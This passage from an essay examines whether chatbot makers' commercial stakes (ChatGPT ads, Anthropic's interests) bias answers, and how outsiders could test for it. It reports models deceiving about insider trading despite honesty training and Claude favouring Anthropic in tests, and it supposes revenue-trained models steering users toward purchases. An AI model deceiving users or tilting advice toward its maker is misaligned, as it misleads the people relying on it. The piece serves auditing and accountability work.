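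In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI reported that its own monitoring found no impact on measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed the ads. This is reasonable evidence that the ads don't annoy people much, but poor evidence about whether the chatbot's answers steer users, because users who don't notice the steering have no reason to trust the chatbot less.

None of this is evidence that advertising has changed ChatGPT's answers, but outsiders could partly test whether it has. They could ask the same questions from accounts with ads and accounts without. A difference would be worrying, but finding none would prove little if the same trained model serves both. A better test would be whether ChatGPT recommends a company more often after the company starts advertising, compared with similar companies that don't advertise. Even this test wouldn't detect a general bias towards buying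 things, because that would benefit advertisers and their competitors alike.

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) begins large-scale research from outside OpenAI by examining who sees the ads. To find out whether ad revenue affects ChatGPT's answers through training, an auditor would need OpenAI's records of what it rewarded and why it released one version instead of another.

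### A model that knows the stake and gives it no weight

Anthropic says that Claude will remain free of ads, that advertisers will not influence its answers, and that those answers will not include product placements nobody asked for. This removes the advertising stake instead of hiding it. But Anthropic still gains when people choose Claude over a rival, and it can't realistically hide this from a model that knows who made it.

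In the constitution it uses to train Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to disregard most of this interest. Claude should consider legal, financial and reputational harm that its own behaviour could cause the company. Beyond that, it should give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs, advises or helps people. If Claude would help someone write a critical news story about another company, it should give the same help with one about Anthropic. Anthropic also says it doesn't want Claude to value the company's commercial success for its own sake.

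Training a model to set its maker's interest aside has an advantage over hiding that interest, because it still works if the model guesses what the interest is. The model can read about it in the news and still give the same advice. It can also be more candid with users who ask whether a chatbot's owner earns money from a recommendation. They deserve an accurate answer, and a model that doesn't know about the arrangement can't give one.

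The evidence that such training works is mixed. Onyame and colleagues' honesty training reduced but did not eliminate deception about insider trading, a situation the training didn't cover. Claude models favoured Anthropic in the tests on company news and the AI bubble. Those tests don't measure how biased Claude would have been without the constitution, but they show that writing the rule down was not enough to prevent the bias.

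The exception for harm to Anthropic also requires judgement. If Claude helps someone commit fraud, the company may face a lawsuit, and the constitution lets Claude consider that. If Claude tells a customer that a competitor's model would suit them better, Anthropic also loses money, but Claude is supposed to give the advice anyway. A model could mistake the second kind of loss for the first, which would bias its advice towards the company.

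A more basic limit is that a model can set aside only an interest it recognises. If training on revenue had taught a chatbot to recommend new chairs, it might sincerely believe that most squeaking chairs need replacing. It could then perfectly follow a rule against favouring its owner and still make its owner money. The rule counters a model's inclination to help its owner, but it doesn't protect against a reward or selection process that already includes the stake, and the company with the stake controls both.

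Outsiders can at least test whether a model follows such a rule. They could invent two similar products and ask the model to recommend one, saying in half the questions that its maker sells the first and in the other half that it sells the second. If the model recommends the first product 60 percent of the time when it is labelled as the maker's and 50 percent when the second is, about 200 answers for each labelling are enough to distinguish the difference from chance. A difference of two percentage points would take about 5,000 each. A bias that small could still matter, because ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). If one in a hundred of them asked for one recommendation a week, a two-point bias would change 240,000 recommendations a week.
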